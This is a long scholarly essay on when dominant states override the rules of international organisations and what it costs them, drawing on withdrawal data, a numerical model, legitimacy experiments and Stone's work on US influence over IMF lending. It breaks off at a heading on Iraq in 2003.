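In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving a disappointing organisation (exit) and complaining and trying to change it (voice). *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) applies this distinction to states. Voice includes debating, voting, making backroom deals and asking for flexibility under the rules. Governments use voice every day, and exit often comes after voice has failed.

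Some responses fall between the two. A member can stay but withhold money, as Japan threatened to do. It can obstruct, as the United States did by blocking the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body. Or it can keep its seat and build an alternative, as with the Chiang Mai Initiative. These all count as defection, but complaining doesn't.

Most of these options are of little use to a weak member facing an override. Withholding money hurts only if the member pays a lot, and building an alternative takes money and partners. Voting is easy, but an override by definition sets aside the procedure in which votes would count. The weak member can still object afterwards, but whether this helps depends on who else is angry.

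Members also stay for reasons that have little to do with what they gain from membership. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* (2026), an explainer by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, lists the resources a country has put into membership, the administrative burden of leaving, inertia and loyalty to the institution. A country that leaves may also look less reliable to investors and other governments. Political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, and other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it.

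These costs let the dominant state override the rules more often before a weak member leaves. If leaving cost the weak member in the worked example the equivalent of 3 a year, it would stay for anything above 1 instead of 4, and would tolerate overrides in three years out of ten instead of two. The override cost K could then fall from 32 to 28 without causing the weak member to leave.

### How often states leave

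Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have also counted how often states leave. Their data cover 198 countries and 534 formal organisations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out, usually temporarily, made up 101 of them. The other 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide.

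The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 of the organisations, and Good Authority reports that they occurred in 2 percent of country-years. They showed no upward trend in the last decade or so of the data, even though the number of organisations had grown.

About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate some change. Governments were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or if their power was declining. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) explains the link with declining power by suggesting that a declining state has reason to take drastic action now because it expects its bargaining position to get worse. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and organisations with more authority did not lose more members.

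States did not follow through on about 90 percent of their threats to withdraw from international organisations, but some threats worked. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself, and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. Actually leaving has a weaker record and rarely brings about deep change on its own. About half of the countries that withdraw eventually come back, sometimes after reforms.

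In the mid-1980s, even the United States failed when it demanded that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, give the biggest contributors more say. UNESCO refused, and the United States left. Lipscy points out that serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. Brazil left the League of Nations after failing to get a permanent seat on its Council, and never returned.

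The low withdrawal rate doesn't show that members are content, because some may be unable to leave and others may have got enough of what they wanted by threatening to leave. Published counts of withdrawals don't separate those that followed an override from the rest, so we can't use them to estimate how often an override drives a member out.

Members of some older unions left because one member had too much control. Denmark, Norway and Sweden formed the Kalmar Union in 1397, with one king and a common foreign policy. According to Lipscy, it grew strained as government became concentrated in Denmark and foreign policy seemed to favour Danish interests, and it broke up in 1521. Resentment of Guatemala, which held 44 percent of the seats in the federal congress in 1825, helped end the Central American Federation within a few decades. But the members of both unions could go back to governing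 themselves, which is a better alternative than a country in a financial crisis has.

Some of the withdrawal data suggest that alternatives matter. One peak in withdrawals came between 1949 and 1952, when the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO, and formed regional organisations. The United States has withdrawn from 18 organisations, compared with an average of about three among countries that have left at least one. But it also belongs to many organisations, so this doesn't prove that powerful states leave more readily.

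One state's departure doesn't usually lead to others unless that state is economically or politically powerful. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. They may have been following Britain's lead or may already have had the same complaint.

Withdrawals do not usually end an organisation either. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) casts doubt on any general link, but finds that the risk rises when founding members leave. A dominant state considering an override therefore has little to fear from losing one small member that joined late, and more to fear from losing a founder or a partner important enough that others might follow it out.

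## What makes an override costly: being seen, being frequent or being wrong?

A dominant state that overrides the rules can lose other members' cooperation because they learn of the override, because they come to expect overrides more often, or because the result harms them or offends a norm they share. An override may have only some of these effects. The IMF's directors might watch the United States push through a loan that turns out well for everybody, or a country might suffer from a decision for years without learning who was behind it.

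### What secrecy is worth

The worked example assumed that the weak member notices every override. If it notices each one only with probability s, the override cost is

K = c + s × p × V

As before, c is the direct cost and V is the value of cooperation to the dominant state, but p is now how much a noticed override raises the chance that cooperation ends. The table uses the earlier values of c = 2, p = 0.5 and V = 60.

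| Chance that the member notices an override (s) | Override cost (K) | Yearly chance of an override | Yearly chance of an override that the member notices | Weak member's yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 0.43 | 0.30 | −2.75 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.26 | −9.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 | −16.25 |

When s falls from 1 to 0.4, K falls from 32 to 14, and the yearly chance of an override rises from 0.2 to 0.65. Overrides then add an average of 8.45 a year to what the dominant state gets, up from 0.8, for as long as the weak member stays. This gives the dominant state a strong incentive to hide its overrides.

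The weak member can't make up for poor visibility by threatening a harsher response. Even if it were certain to end cooperation after any override it noticed (p = 1), K would be only 26 at s = 0.4, and the dominant state would still override the rules in 35 percent of years. To limit overrides to one year in five, the member has to notice at least half of them, however severely it would react.

Moderate secrecy can make a dominant state look worse, because the state overrides more often when it expects some overrides to go unnoticed. The member notices more overrides at s = 0.7 or 0.4 than it would if it could see everything, and notices fewer only when s is below about 0.27.

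### What members can work out for themselves

Members who suffer a bad outcome can sometimes infer the cause. In the example this is easy, because a year at −20 always means an override. Real results are noisier, so suppose that one ordinary year in ten is also bad, through bad luck, and that ordinary years, including the bad ones, average 10. A member should then expect about three bad years in ten if overrides happen in 20 percent of years, and about seven if they happen in 65 percent. At the lower rate, the chance of seven or more bad years in ten is less than one in a hundred. After a decade with seven bad years, the member would therefore have good reason to suspect the dominant state, even if it had never caught that state overriding a rule.

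But a decade is a long time, and this only works if those harmed are keeping track. That is unlikely when the IMF spreads the cost of a loan on easy terms over its whole membership. Members who see only the pattern of loans may also blame the United States for larger loans that Chwieroth traced to the staff's own preferences.

### How one override changes what members expect

Members also learn from an override how many more to expect. Suppose a restrained dominant state overrides the rules one year in ten, and a habitual one does so one year in two. The weak member doesn't know which kind it faces, but initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the state is restrained. It therefore expects overrides in 18 percent of years, which is just low enough for it to join.

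If an override comes in the first year, the chance that the state habitually overrides the rules rises from 20 to 56 percent. The member now expects overrides in 32 percent of years and would do better to leave. If the same override comes after three years without one, that chance is only 18 percent, so the member expects overrides in 17 percent of years and stays. So p depends on the dominant state's record, and in a new organisation the state has no record of restraint to offset an early override.

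Secrecy makes a good record less convincing. If the member knows that it notices only 40 percent of overrides, three years in which it saw none might mean that it missed some. When it notices an override in the fourth year, the chance that the state is habitual rises to 42 percent and the expected rate to 27 percent, so the member leaves. Concealment therefore lowers s but can raise p.

### Exceptions that members don't mind

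Some departures from the rules do little harm. Stone reports that Kleine found no tension between informality and legitimacy in the exceptions EU governments make for one another. These exceptions give each government a reason to plead for special treatment it doesn't need, so the government holding the Council's rotating presidency acts as a kind of judge. The others trust it to broker a compromise if it has no stake in the matter, and if it does have one, it leaves the decision to the next presidency. Kleine credits this practice with much of the EU's resilience.

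Governments lose little by using these exceptions, as with the escape clauses in trade agreements, because any government may need one someday and a neutral party checks whether each is justified. A hegemon's override is usually not available to other governments, and no neutral party reviews it.

Objections to an override may also come from people outside government. Stone points out that the political concessions a borrower makes in return for American help can damage the organisation's legitimacy among the borrower's population, even if the government is content.

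### Who gets to see what

The kind of authority that members delegate largely determines how visible an override is (s). Because judges must give reasons, political pressure on a court tends to show up as a ruling that doesn't fit earlier cases. WTO panels, for example, follow case law, which the losing side's lawyers can check. In a legislature, member states see the debate but may miss earlier deals over the agenda. When an executive has wide discretion, outsiders have little to check, because several different decisions would have been within the rules. The vague criteria for the IMF's 2018 loan to Argentina caused this problem.

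An organisation can also be open to one audience and closed to another. By 2013, according to Stone, the IMF had become far more open with the public about the conditions of its loans, but its decision-making remained opaque to its own members. Deputy finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, still held conference calls before important lending decisions, and few people could find out who had asked for a loan's conditions.

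Publishing more documents can help. The WTO began to release more of its documents in 2002. *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) summarises a study by Park and Kim, which found that national newspapers then covered the organisation more, and that this coverage affected how WTO staff reported on divisions among the members. Openness therefore changes what the records say as well as who reads them, and officials who expect outside readers may write less candidly.

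There are good reasons for some secrecy. Vabulas and Snidal, whose work Stone introduces, describe a chemical weapons regime with broad membership and transparent monitoring that exists alongside an informal club of powerful states that share confidential information. Advanced AI would create a similar need for confidentiality. Morse (2025) argues in *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times* that informal bodies also attract fewer political attacks because the public rarely sees what they do, but that this makes them less accountable. A dominant state that wants to avoid notice would probably see this as an advantage.

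### Equal votes and unequal results at the WTO

A powerful state may be able to get its way without breaking any rule. The WTO, like its forerunner the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), makes decisions by consensus, so any member can formally block a decision. *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (Steinberg, 2002) examines how the results could still be so unequal.

Steinberg argues that when governments bargain within the rules, a consensus leaves everyone better off and divides the gains fairly evenly. But powerful states can also use power from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets. This invisibly weights the process in their favour and may leave some countries worse off than before. Governments have opened rounds of trade talks with the first kind of bargaining and closed them with the second, and the closing stage produces binding law. The United States and the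 European Community dominated the agenda throughout.

The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, shows how this worked. In 1990 American negotiators settled on a plan that some of them called "the power play", and the European Community backed it. All the new agreements would go into a single package that bound every WTO member. The United States and the Community would then join the WTO and withdraw from their old GATT commitments. Developing countries could refuse the package, but they would lose their guaranteed access to the American and European markets. This was the go-it-alone power that Gruber describes.

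Steinberg argues that the consensus rule survives because it helps powerful states learn what the others want and will accept, which they use in setting the agenda, and because it lets everyone uphold the principle that sovereign states are equal. Steinberg calls this organised hypocrisy.

The power play left the formal procedure intact, so strictly speaking it was not an override. Every government could see how the bargain had turned out, but there was no breach to expose. Rules that make breaches visible offer little protection against a state that can get the same result without a breach.

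### Why would legitimacy restrain a powerful state?

In Stone's theory, legitimacy restrains the dominant state because the other members can stop participating. Other scholars give different reasons, which imply different answers about which overrides are costly.

John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a major war practises strategic restraint by tying itself to institutions that limit what it can do. It could dominate everyone else, but this would be expensive and its lead will not last forever. If it restrains itself, weaker states have less reason to fear it and they accept its leadership, and the institutions may go on serving its interests after it has declined. On this view, an override does damage by casting doubt on the promise of restraint, so visible and frequent overrides do the most harm. Tallberg and Verhaegen explain in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions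 among Rising and Established Powers* that Ikenberry is fairly optimistic about existing institutions accommodating rising powers, whereas power transition theorists expect the established powers to refuse.

Ian Hurd uses legitimacy in its more common sense, as a belief that one ought to obey, and *China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey 2024) adopts the same definition. When others comply willingly, the dominant state can get things done through the organisation with little effort. It loses this advantage if it openly treats the rules as optional. An override could therefore hurt the dominant state even if it harms nobody else, because it weakens others' reason for obeying.

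David Lake, who reviewed *Controlling Institutions* in 2012, sees authority as an exchange. The dominant state provides order, such as security and stable conditions for trade, and weaker states accept its right to command them within limits. An override that preserves order might therefore do the dominant state little harm even if everyone sees it, while a lawful decision that leaves members in chaos could harm it a lot. Lake's later book *Indirect Rule* describes a harsher arrangement, in which the dominant power supports a sympathetic faction that controls the weaker state. This can be expensive and can drag the dominant power into unwanted conflicts, as Fordham notes in a short review. Under this arrangement, a government's cooperation may reflect only what its ruling faction wants.

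These accounts differ most over a member that has nowhere else to go. If only the threat of leaving restrains the dominant state, it can treat such a member very badly. If Hurd is right, doing so still hurts the dominant state, because the member stays but stops complying willingly and has to be pressured or paid each time. On Lake's account, the member could also withdraw its consent when the order it receives no longer justifies obeying the dominant state's commands.

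### What changes people's trust?

Researchers have tested parts of this with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different information about an organisation and then rate it. Arias and Hulvey surveyed 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France. Each respondent read that a Swiss, Chinese or American national had won election to a top UN post. The UN's perceived legitimacy was about nine percentage points lower when the winner was Chinese rather than Swiss, and the drop was larger in France (ten points) than in Brazil (seven). An American winner lowered it by about five points, although the effect was not statistically significant in Brazil alone.

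Winning an election breaks no rules, so people were reacting to the prospect of great-power control, not to an override. There was also little sign of such control. Arias and Hulvey examined 12,481 projects by 11 UN agencies from 1988 to 2022 and found that having a Chinese head had little effect on which countries benefited. In a separate experiment with 200 people who had worked at international organisations, the head's nationality didn't significantly change which projects they chose. A dominant state can evidently make people trust an organisation somewhat less just by being prominent in it.

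People also respond to how an organisation distributes its votes. *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations* (McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in Argentina, China and Turkey. People who read that developing countries had gained influence at the IMF were more willing for their country to work with it than people who read that rich countries had more say. The information worked mainly by making the Fund seem fairer to borrowers, with little evidence that people expected better loan terms. A later version, McDowell and Gueorguiev's *Developing Country Representation and Public Attitudes Toward International Organizations*, added South Africa and again found that more say for developing countries raised support.

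This suggests that an unfair procedure does damage in itself, apart from any harm that results from it. But results matter too. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, gave people in four countries varying information about procedure and performance. For the IMF, every quality they tested affected people's confidence, according to Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*. In security, only democratic procedure and democratic performance did. Nothing they tested changed confidence in the UN's climate convention, perhaps because people trust it for its purpose. If so, an override might do less damage in an organisation whose goal people strongly support.

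A pair of experiments on the US Federal Reserve, by Allen and Sahasrabuddhe, separates the two effects more clearly. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that information about the Fed's procedures changed people's trust in it but not their support for its policies, while information about its performance changed their support but not their trust. By analogy, an override that turned out well could maintain support for the decision but reduce trust in the organisation.

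Who tells people about an override also matters. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* describes an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of three countries. Statements by governments and civil society groups changed people's views of five organisations more than statements by the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. Whether the criticism was about procedure or performance made no difference. An organisation that tries to explain away an override is therefore at a disadvantage against a government that complains about it.

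Publicity about a dominant state's control of an international organisation can also reduce support for that organisation among some of the state's own voters. *At What Cost* (Brutger and Clark, 2021) found that when Americans heard that US funding buys influence over international organisations, conservatives became more willing to fund them, but liberals preferred to cut the funding.

Lenders that look independent have an advantage with the public abroad. According to Dellmuth and Tallberg, Bulman and colleagues found that people in nine middle-income countries preferred loans from the IMF, the World Bank or private lenders to loans from the United States, and liked Chinese loans least. Part of the IMF's value to the United States is therefore that it is separate from the US Treasury, and overrides that make the two look alike would waste that value.

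None of these experiments tests covert influence directly. Participants read about voting power, elected leaders, or qualities such as fairness, not about a powerful state quietly setting aside a rule. A direct test would describe the same loan and results to everyone but tell only some participants that the United States had arranged the loan privately. Without this comparison, we can't use the experiments to estimate p. A nine-point fall in a survey is also a change in attitudes, while p is about what governments do.

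### Do governments act on lost trust?

Officials and other leading figures may judge organisations differently from the public. Tallberg and Verhaegen used a 2017–2019 survey of 722 political and social elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Those who thought their own country had more influence in an organisation did not have more confidence in it, but those who believed it was democratic, effective and fair did. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, confidence might have led to those beliefs rather than resulted from them. Still, it suggests that an override might do little to reduce elites' confidence in an organisation if it only reduces their country's influence, and more if they see it as unfair or incompetent.

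There is some evidence that governments respond to public opinion. Dellmuth and Tallberg report an experiment by Sommerer and Tallberg in which national politicians took public opinion into account when deciding how much authority and money to give international organisations. Public opposition in Europe also helped to stop a trade agreement between the EU and the United States in 2016. But public opposition and criticism by governments don't reliably weaken an organisation. Sommerer and colleagues found that organisations had less capacity afterwards in some analyses, while in others the effect was positive or depended on circumstances.

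Some scholars doubt that public opinion matters much, because most citizens take little interest in international organisations and have few ways of holding them to account. A hidden override would be especially unlikely to get their attention. The governments that know about it, and so could expose it, may be among those with the most reason to keep quiet. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues found that member states defend the IMF more often than they blame it, and argue that blaming it would make cooperation harder.

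## Does a dominant state ration its overrides?

Stone's theory requires overrides to be exceptional, and the IMF is the best place to check whether they are. The IMF records the conditions it attaches to its loans, so researchers can compare borrowers that matter to the United States with those that don't.

### How a loan programme works

The IMF pays out a loan in instalments in return for promised economic reforms. Some of the loan's conditions are numerical targets with a test date, such as a limit on government borrowing. If the borrower misses one, the next payment stops unless the Executive Board grants a waiver. The IMF considers other conditions, such as privatising a company, in its assessment, but missing one doesn't automatically stop the money.

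A powerful member can help a borrower by getting it a larger loan, fewer conditions, or lenient treatment when it misses its targets. The member doesn't have to win a vote, because the board nearly always approves the managing director's proposal unchanged. Stone argues that unanimity and confidential negotiations help the United States in practice, although they appear to protect the Fund's independence. The United States has its own ways to get information and shape the proposal before it reaches the board.

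### What Stone tested

The United States originally insisted on attaching conditions to IMF loans, over the objections of the other members. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone nevertheless predicted that when the United States influenced an individual loan, it would reduce the conditions as a favour to a client. Stone expected it to do this only for strategically important countries, and only when they badly needed the money. Stone reasoned that a borrower has limited influence in Washington and won't use it up on a loan it could do without.

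A rival theory is that the Fund's staff want more power and impose as many conditions as they can. If so, the neediest borrowers should face the most conditions, because they are least able to refuse.

Stone used the IMF's records for the 96 countries that had programmes between 1992 and 2002. Stone sorted loan conditions into 19 categories, such as public debt, banking and trade, and counted how many categories applied to a borrower at a time. The count left out anything a country had to do before the board would approve its loan. Unlike the raw number of conditions, it measures how much of a country's economic policy the Fund was trying to control. In an average month, six categories applied.

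Stone also needed to know how much each side wanted an agreement, since this affects its bargaining power. The difficulty is that a loan requires a government that applies and a Fund that agrees. When there is no loan, the records don't show which of them was unwilling. Stone therefore estimated both decisions together, with a model in which

Probability that a programme starts = Φ(g, f; ρ)

Here g is the government's interest in a loan and f is the Fund's willingness to lend. Each is a weighted sum of facts about the country, such as its debts and its currency reserves. Φ is the probability that both sides favour the loan, and ρ is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two decisions. Stone fitted the model to 14,440 monthly observations of countries with no programme in force. Stone then used the estimates in a second model to explain the number of categories of conditions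 in 2,794 observations of programmes.

To separate the two decisions, Stone had to assume that some facts affect only one of them. He assumed, for example, that a recent election affects only whether the government applies, and that American aid affects only whether the Fund agrees. The assumption about aid is questionable, because the United States might also encourage its clients to apply.

### Fewer conditions for clients in trouble

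Countries that received American aid were 39 percent more likely to have a programme approved. Aid from other rich countries had no detectable effect.

Borrowers that received more American aid also faced fewer conditions, but only if they were at least as vulnerable as the average country in a programme. That meant spending at least 18 percent of export earnings on debt payments, having at least 10 percent of debt due within a year, and trading the equivalent of at least two-thirds of GDP. For a highly vulnerable country with a capable administration, a large increase in American aid (one standard deviation) reduced the scope of conditions by a third. For a country with low vulnerability and a weak administration, the same increase went with about 20 percent more conditions, although few borrowers were like this.

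Among countries that received no American aid, vulnerability did not affect the Fund's conditions. This contradicts the rival theory, which predicts that the Fund takes advantage of desperate borrowers. Governments that were keener to borrow got slightly fewer conditions. Stone concludes that the Fund ran ordinary programmes by itself and that the United States intervened when an important client was in trouble.

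Conditions in ordinary programmes also varied with the borrower's domestic politics. Each additional party in a governing coalition reduced their scope by about 2 percent, and presidential systems got 7 percent fewer conditions than parliamentary ones. Staff preferences may also matter most in these programmes. Stone suggests that the favouritism Chwieroth found among IMF staff could operate mainly in smaller countries and in normal times, though we can't tell from Chwieroth's research design whether staff influence and American influence affect the same loans.

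Some of these results are firmer than others. Stone also argues that the United States does less for countries with weak administrations, but his estimate is not statistically significant. How often a borrower voted with the United States at the UN didn't matter either, so the case for American influence depends on aid as the measure of a country's importance, and aid may reflect something else. Stone answers that any hidden factor would have to operate only in vulnerable countries. That rules out many candidates, but not the possibility that the United States gives its clients extra money of its own in a crisis, so that their reforms don't need to be as harsh.

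### Larger loans and weaker enforcement

*Controlling Institutions* makes the same predictions about loan size and the enforcement of conditions. Stone expects exceptions only for important countries that urgently need money, and illustrates them with crises in Mexico (1994–95), Indonesia and South Korea (1997), Russia (1998) and Argentina (2001). The help came at different stages. According to Stone, what mattered in Mexico and South Korea was the size of the loan. In Russia, Argentina, Ukraine and Turkey, American pressure led the Fund to relax its enforcement. This gave unstable governments temporary relief, but their economic policies eventually failed.

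*The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) analyses monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. When a country broke its promises and the IMF suspended its programme, the suspension was shorter if the country had influence with a rich patron, as measured by American aid, membership of postcolonial institutions and UN votes. Countries with this influence also had their programmes suspended more often, presumably because a government that expects a short suspension has less reason to keep its promises.

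The African results fit less well with the idea that patrons ration their help. The United States had fewer strategic interests in most of these countries than in Mexico or Russia, yet countries close to it were still punished more lightly. Leniency may therefore be more routine in enforcing programmes than in designing them, perhaps because ending a suspension early attracts less attention than approving an unusually large loan.

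Counting programmes can also make intervention look less important than it is. The high-profile cases in which Stone sees American influence include many of the biggest financial crises of the period. A state could leave nine in ten loans alone and still control the ones other members care about most. It could also help the same few countries repeatedly. Argentina benefited in 2001 and, if the reports of political pressure are right, again in 2018 and 2025. The IMF's evaluation office, quoted by Frank Vogl, concluded in 2024 that the 2018 programme had failed to prevent the perception that Argentina was getting relatively favourable treatment.

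### One dominant state or five large shareholders?

Some scholars think states influence the IMF mainly through its formal rules, under which the United States needs other large shareholders' votes to get a loan approved. Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, argue that what look like favours for America's friends could equally be favours for friends of the five largest shareholders at the time (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain). The five have similar friends, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 between their UN voting affinities with borrowing countries from 1983 to 2003.

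To test this, Copelovitch and Powers used data from 1974 to 2014 on up to 159 countries, and compared each country with itself over time. They measured a country's distance from the United States by its UN votes, the treaties it had joined, and its membership of "interventionist" international organisations, which have ways to enforce their decisions. The table shows what happened when a country was one standard deviation further from the United States.

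| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme in a year | Size of loan | Weighted number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.4 points lower | no clear effect | 10 more |
| Treaties | 5.7 points higher | about 60 percent larger | 10 more |
| All major organisations | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Interventionist organisations | no clear effect | no clear effect | 26 more |

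By the treaty measure, countries further from the United States got more and larger loans, the opposite of the pattern expected if it could reliably get loans for its friends. The results for loan conditions fit American influence better, but in two of those three cases a country's average distance from all five shareholders predicted them about as well as its distance from the United States did.

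This is a serious problem for the claim that the United States generally runs the IMF, but less of one for Stone's narrower claim. Copelovitch and Powers mainly criticise the use of UN votes to measure closeness to the United States, whereas Stone's 2008 results depend on aid as the measure. They also looked for an average effect across all borrowers, while Stone expects an effect only for important countries in trouble. The average effect should be weak if the United States rations its help, but it would also be weak if the United States had no special influence, so these results can't confirm Stone's claim.

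Cases in which the large shareholders disagreed are more informative, though their outcomes were mixed. In 1989 Mexico asked for immediate approval of a 40 percent increase in its loan. The United States strongly supported the request, but Copelovitch and Powers report that opposition from Britain and Germany led to a postponement. But when Japan tried to intervene in the Fund's dealings with Indonesia and South Korea, the United States firmly turned it away, according to Stone. Japan was one of the largest shareholders and these were its neighbours, so it should have had more say if influence followed votes.

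In Mexico's next crisis, in 1995, the United States wanted a large IMF loan, while the Europeans wanted a smaller one and more American money. The Fund approved the larger loan. The United States may have overridden the Europeans, but Copelovitch and Powers offer another explanation. Congress had balked at a $40 billion rescue and the Treasury could find only $20 billion, so the other members had reason to believe that the United States could do no more and that the Fund had to fill the gap.

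Copelovitch and Powers also suggest why American intervention inside the Fund might be rare. During the global financial crisis of 2007–2010, the Federal Reserve offered dollars directly to the central banks of countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Singapore. Most countries with this kind of support did not need an IMF loan. If the United States often helps its friends before they reach the Fund, there will be few overrides even though it has not held back.

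### Exceptions for any government in trouble

The European Union's members also depart from their rules, but apparently to help a government under pressure at home rather than to please the strongest member. Kleine (2013) argues in *Informal Governance in the European Union* that governments can't foresee whom a common rule will hurt. A new law may suddenly harm one group so badly that its government comes under pressure to defy the law. Defiance would harm every member, because it would make them doubt one another's commitment to the rules. The governments therefore follow an unwritten norm of accommodating a member that faces pressure it can't manage.

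Kleine's example is a 2007 proposal to define wine as a product of grapes. Producers of a traditional apple wine in the German state of Hesse would have had to rename their drink. The proposal came out during a regional election campaign, the parties competed to denounce it, and some people half-seriously called for Hesse to leave the EU. Under the formal rules, the other governments could have outvoted Germany. Instead they sent the proposal to an informal committee, which gave Germany what it wanted and asked for nothing in return.

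This example doesn't settle whether power matters, because Germany is one of the EU's most powerful members. A better test would be a small country with an equally angry group of producers and an equally close election. Kleine's broader finding, that deference doesn't depend on resources, suggests the small country would get an exception too. Stone's objection that these are routine, low-stakes laws would still apply.

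Kleine also reports that situations like this come up daily in the EU, so exceptions open to every member don't seem to need rationing. The IMF makes some exceptions of this kind. Its lighter conditions for coalition governments and presidential systems seem to accommodate domestic politics, and countries didn't need US support to get them.

### Does rare intervention show restraint?

Suppose the United States does leave most IMF loans alone. It may do so because it fears losing other members' cooperation, or because it seldom cares how a loan turns out. The worked example can represent both possibilities.

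The restrained state is the one from the starting case. It can gain anything from 0 to 40 each year, and its override cost K is 32. The indifferent state has nothing to gain in 79 percent of years and can gain anything from 0 to 40 in the other 21 percent. It places no value on the others' cooperation (V = 0), so its K is only the direct cost of 2.

| | Restrained state | Indifferent state |
|---|---|---|
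| Years in which the gain is greater than the direct cost | 95% | 20% |
| Years with an override | 20% | 20% |
| Average gain when it overrides | 36 | 21 |
| Years with an override if members react more strongly (p rises from 0.5 to 0.55) | 12.5% | 20% |

Both states override the rules in one year in five, so we can't tell them apart by counting overrides. But they would behave very differently if circumstances changed. If the indifferent state started to have something at stake every year, it would override the rules in 95 percent of years, because it never feared the other members' reaction.

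Stone's theory includes both explanations. In ordinary times, Stone writes, the United States has no compelling interest in the details of a loan's conditions, and businesses in rich countries are generally content with what the Fund does by itself. Stone interprets the finding that American aid helps only vulnerable borrowers as a sign that borrowers save their influence until they need it, so the finding doesn't show restraint by the United States either.

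When the United States refuses a request, it may be doing so only to keep the Fund's conditions credible, not because it is worried about the other members. That concern for credibility is part of the direct cost in the worked example. The 2008 study supports the view that intervention is selective, but it can't show how much of that selectivity comes from fear that others will defect.

If one override makes members suspicious, a state that rations its overrides should be more reluctant to attempt another soon afterwards. Yet three of the five crises in Stone's book, those in Indonesia, South Korea and Russia, came in 1997 and 1998. The United States seems to have intervened when crises occurred, with no obvious pause to let other members' suspicions fade. This is weak evidence, since each crisis may have been serious enough to justify an override even if it made members much more suspicious,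 and Stone chose the five as illustrations.

Records of requests that the United States refused would be more useful. They would be direct evidence of restraint if they showed that American officials turned down an important ally because they expected other members to borrow elsewhere or withhold money, rather than because the loan was bad economic policy. Researchers could also compare similar crises before and after members gained another source of emergency funds, such as the Chiang Mai Initiative. A restrained state should intervene less once other members can borrow elsewhere, while an indifferent one would intervene as much as before.

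We can also look at what the dominant state gives weaker members in return for tolerating its influence. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, argues that practices favouring the great powers survive only if small states go along with them, and that selective access to the Fund's money can secure this cooperation from the states most able to cause damage. If Luongo is right, the great powers need small states' cooperation enough to give them something for it, which would support Stone's participation constraint more directly than the rarity of American intervention does. It would also mean that some unusually generous loans are made to keep small states willing to accept overrides, and are not themselves overrides on behalf of America's friends.

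## What followed when the exceptions became open?

If a dominant state loses other states' cooperation when it overrides the rules, the loss should be easiest to see after exceptions that everybody knew about. This section looks at five such episodes since 1997, although not all of them are overrides in the strict sense. The United States used informal influence on the IMF's Asian loans in 1997. In 2003 it went around the UN Security Council to invade Iraq. At the WTO it used a veto that the rules give every member. In 2025 and 2026 it announced that it was leaving dozens of international bodies, and it also imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which it had never joined.

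### Asian borrowers after 1997

Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea all turned to the IMF in the second half of 1997, as investors pulled their money out of the region. American influence was most obvious in South Korea. David Lipton, a senior US Treasury official, flew to Seoul while the IMF's mission was still negotiating. The agreement required South Korea to raise its limit on foreign ownership of listed companies to 50 percent within weeks. The US government had long wanted the country to open its financial markets. Stone counts South Korea as a country that got a larger loan through American influence, but it also had to concede more in return.

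The borrowers' officials saw this first-hand, but the public mostly saw a harsh lender. Koreans still call the episode "the IMF crisis", and a famous photograph from Jakarta shows the Fund's managing director, Michel Camdessus, standing with folded arms over President Suharto as Suharto signs.

All three borrowers stayed in the Fund, but they tried to make sure they would never need it again. South Korea repaid its loan in 2001, Thailand in 2003 and Indonesia in 2006, all ahead of schedule. South Korea's foreign currency reserves grew from about $20 billion at the end of 1997 to about $262 billion ten years later. The Chiang Mai Initiative began in May 2000 as credit lines between pairs of governments and became a common pool of $120 billion in 2010.

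The pool was a limited substitute. At first, a member without an IMF programme could draw only a fifth of its allotment, and by 2025 no member had drawn on the pool. When South Korea needed dollars in October 2008, it got a $30 billion credit line from the US Federal Reserve.

The United States lost some leverage, because it can't use the Fund to influence a government that never borrows. The Fund's outstanding loans fell by more than four-fifths between 2003 and 2007, and it cut several hundred jobs in 2008. But Brazil and Argentina caused much of that decline by repaying early, and the decline didn't last. In 2009, twelve years after the crisis, the Fund's members agreed to triple its resources. Stone lists Japan and China among the main sources of the new money, which they provided as credit lines. Unlike quotas, credit lines don't come with votes, so neither country gained a larger say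 by lending more.

Governments had reasons besides anger at the IMF to build up reserves. Any government that had just run out of foreign currency would want more, however well the IMF had treated it. Buying dollars also keeps a country's currency cheap, which helps its exporters. China built up the largest reserves of all, though it hadn't borrowed from the IMF in 1997. Thais resented American absence more than American control, since the United States put none of its own money into their rescue. The regional fund is better evidence of a reaction to the IMF than the reserves are, but it was the smaller response.

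### Iraq, 2003

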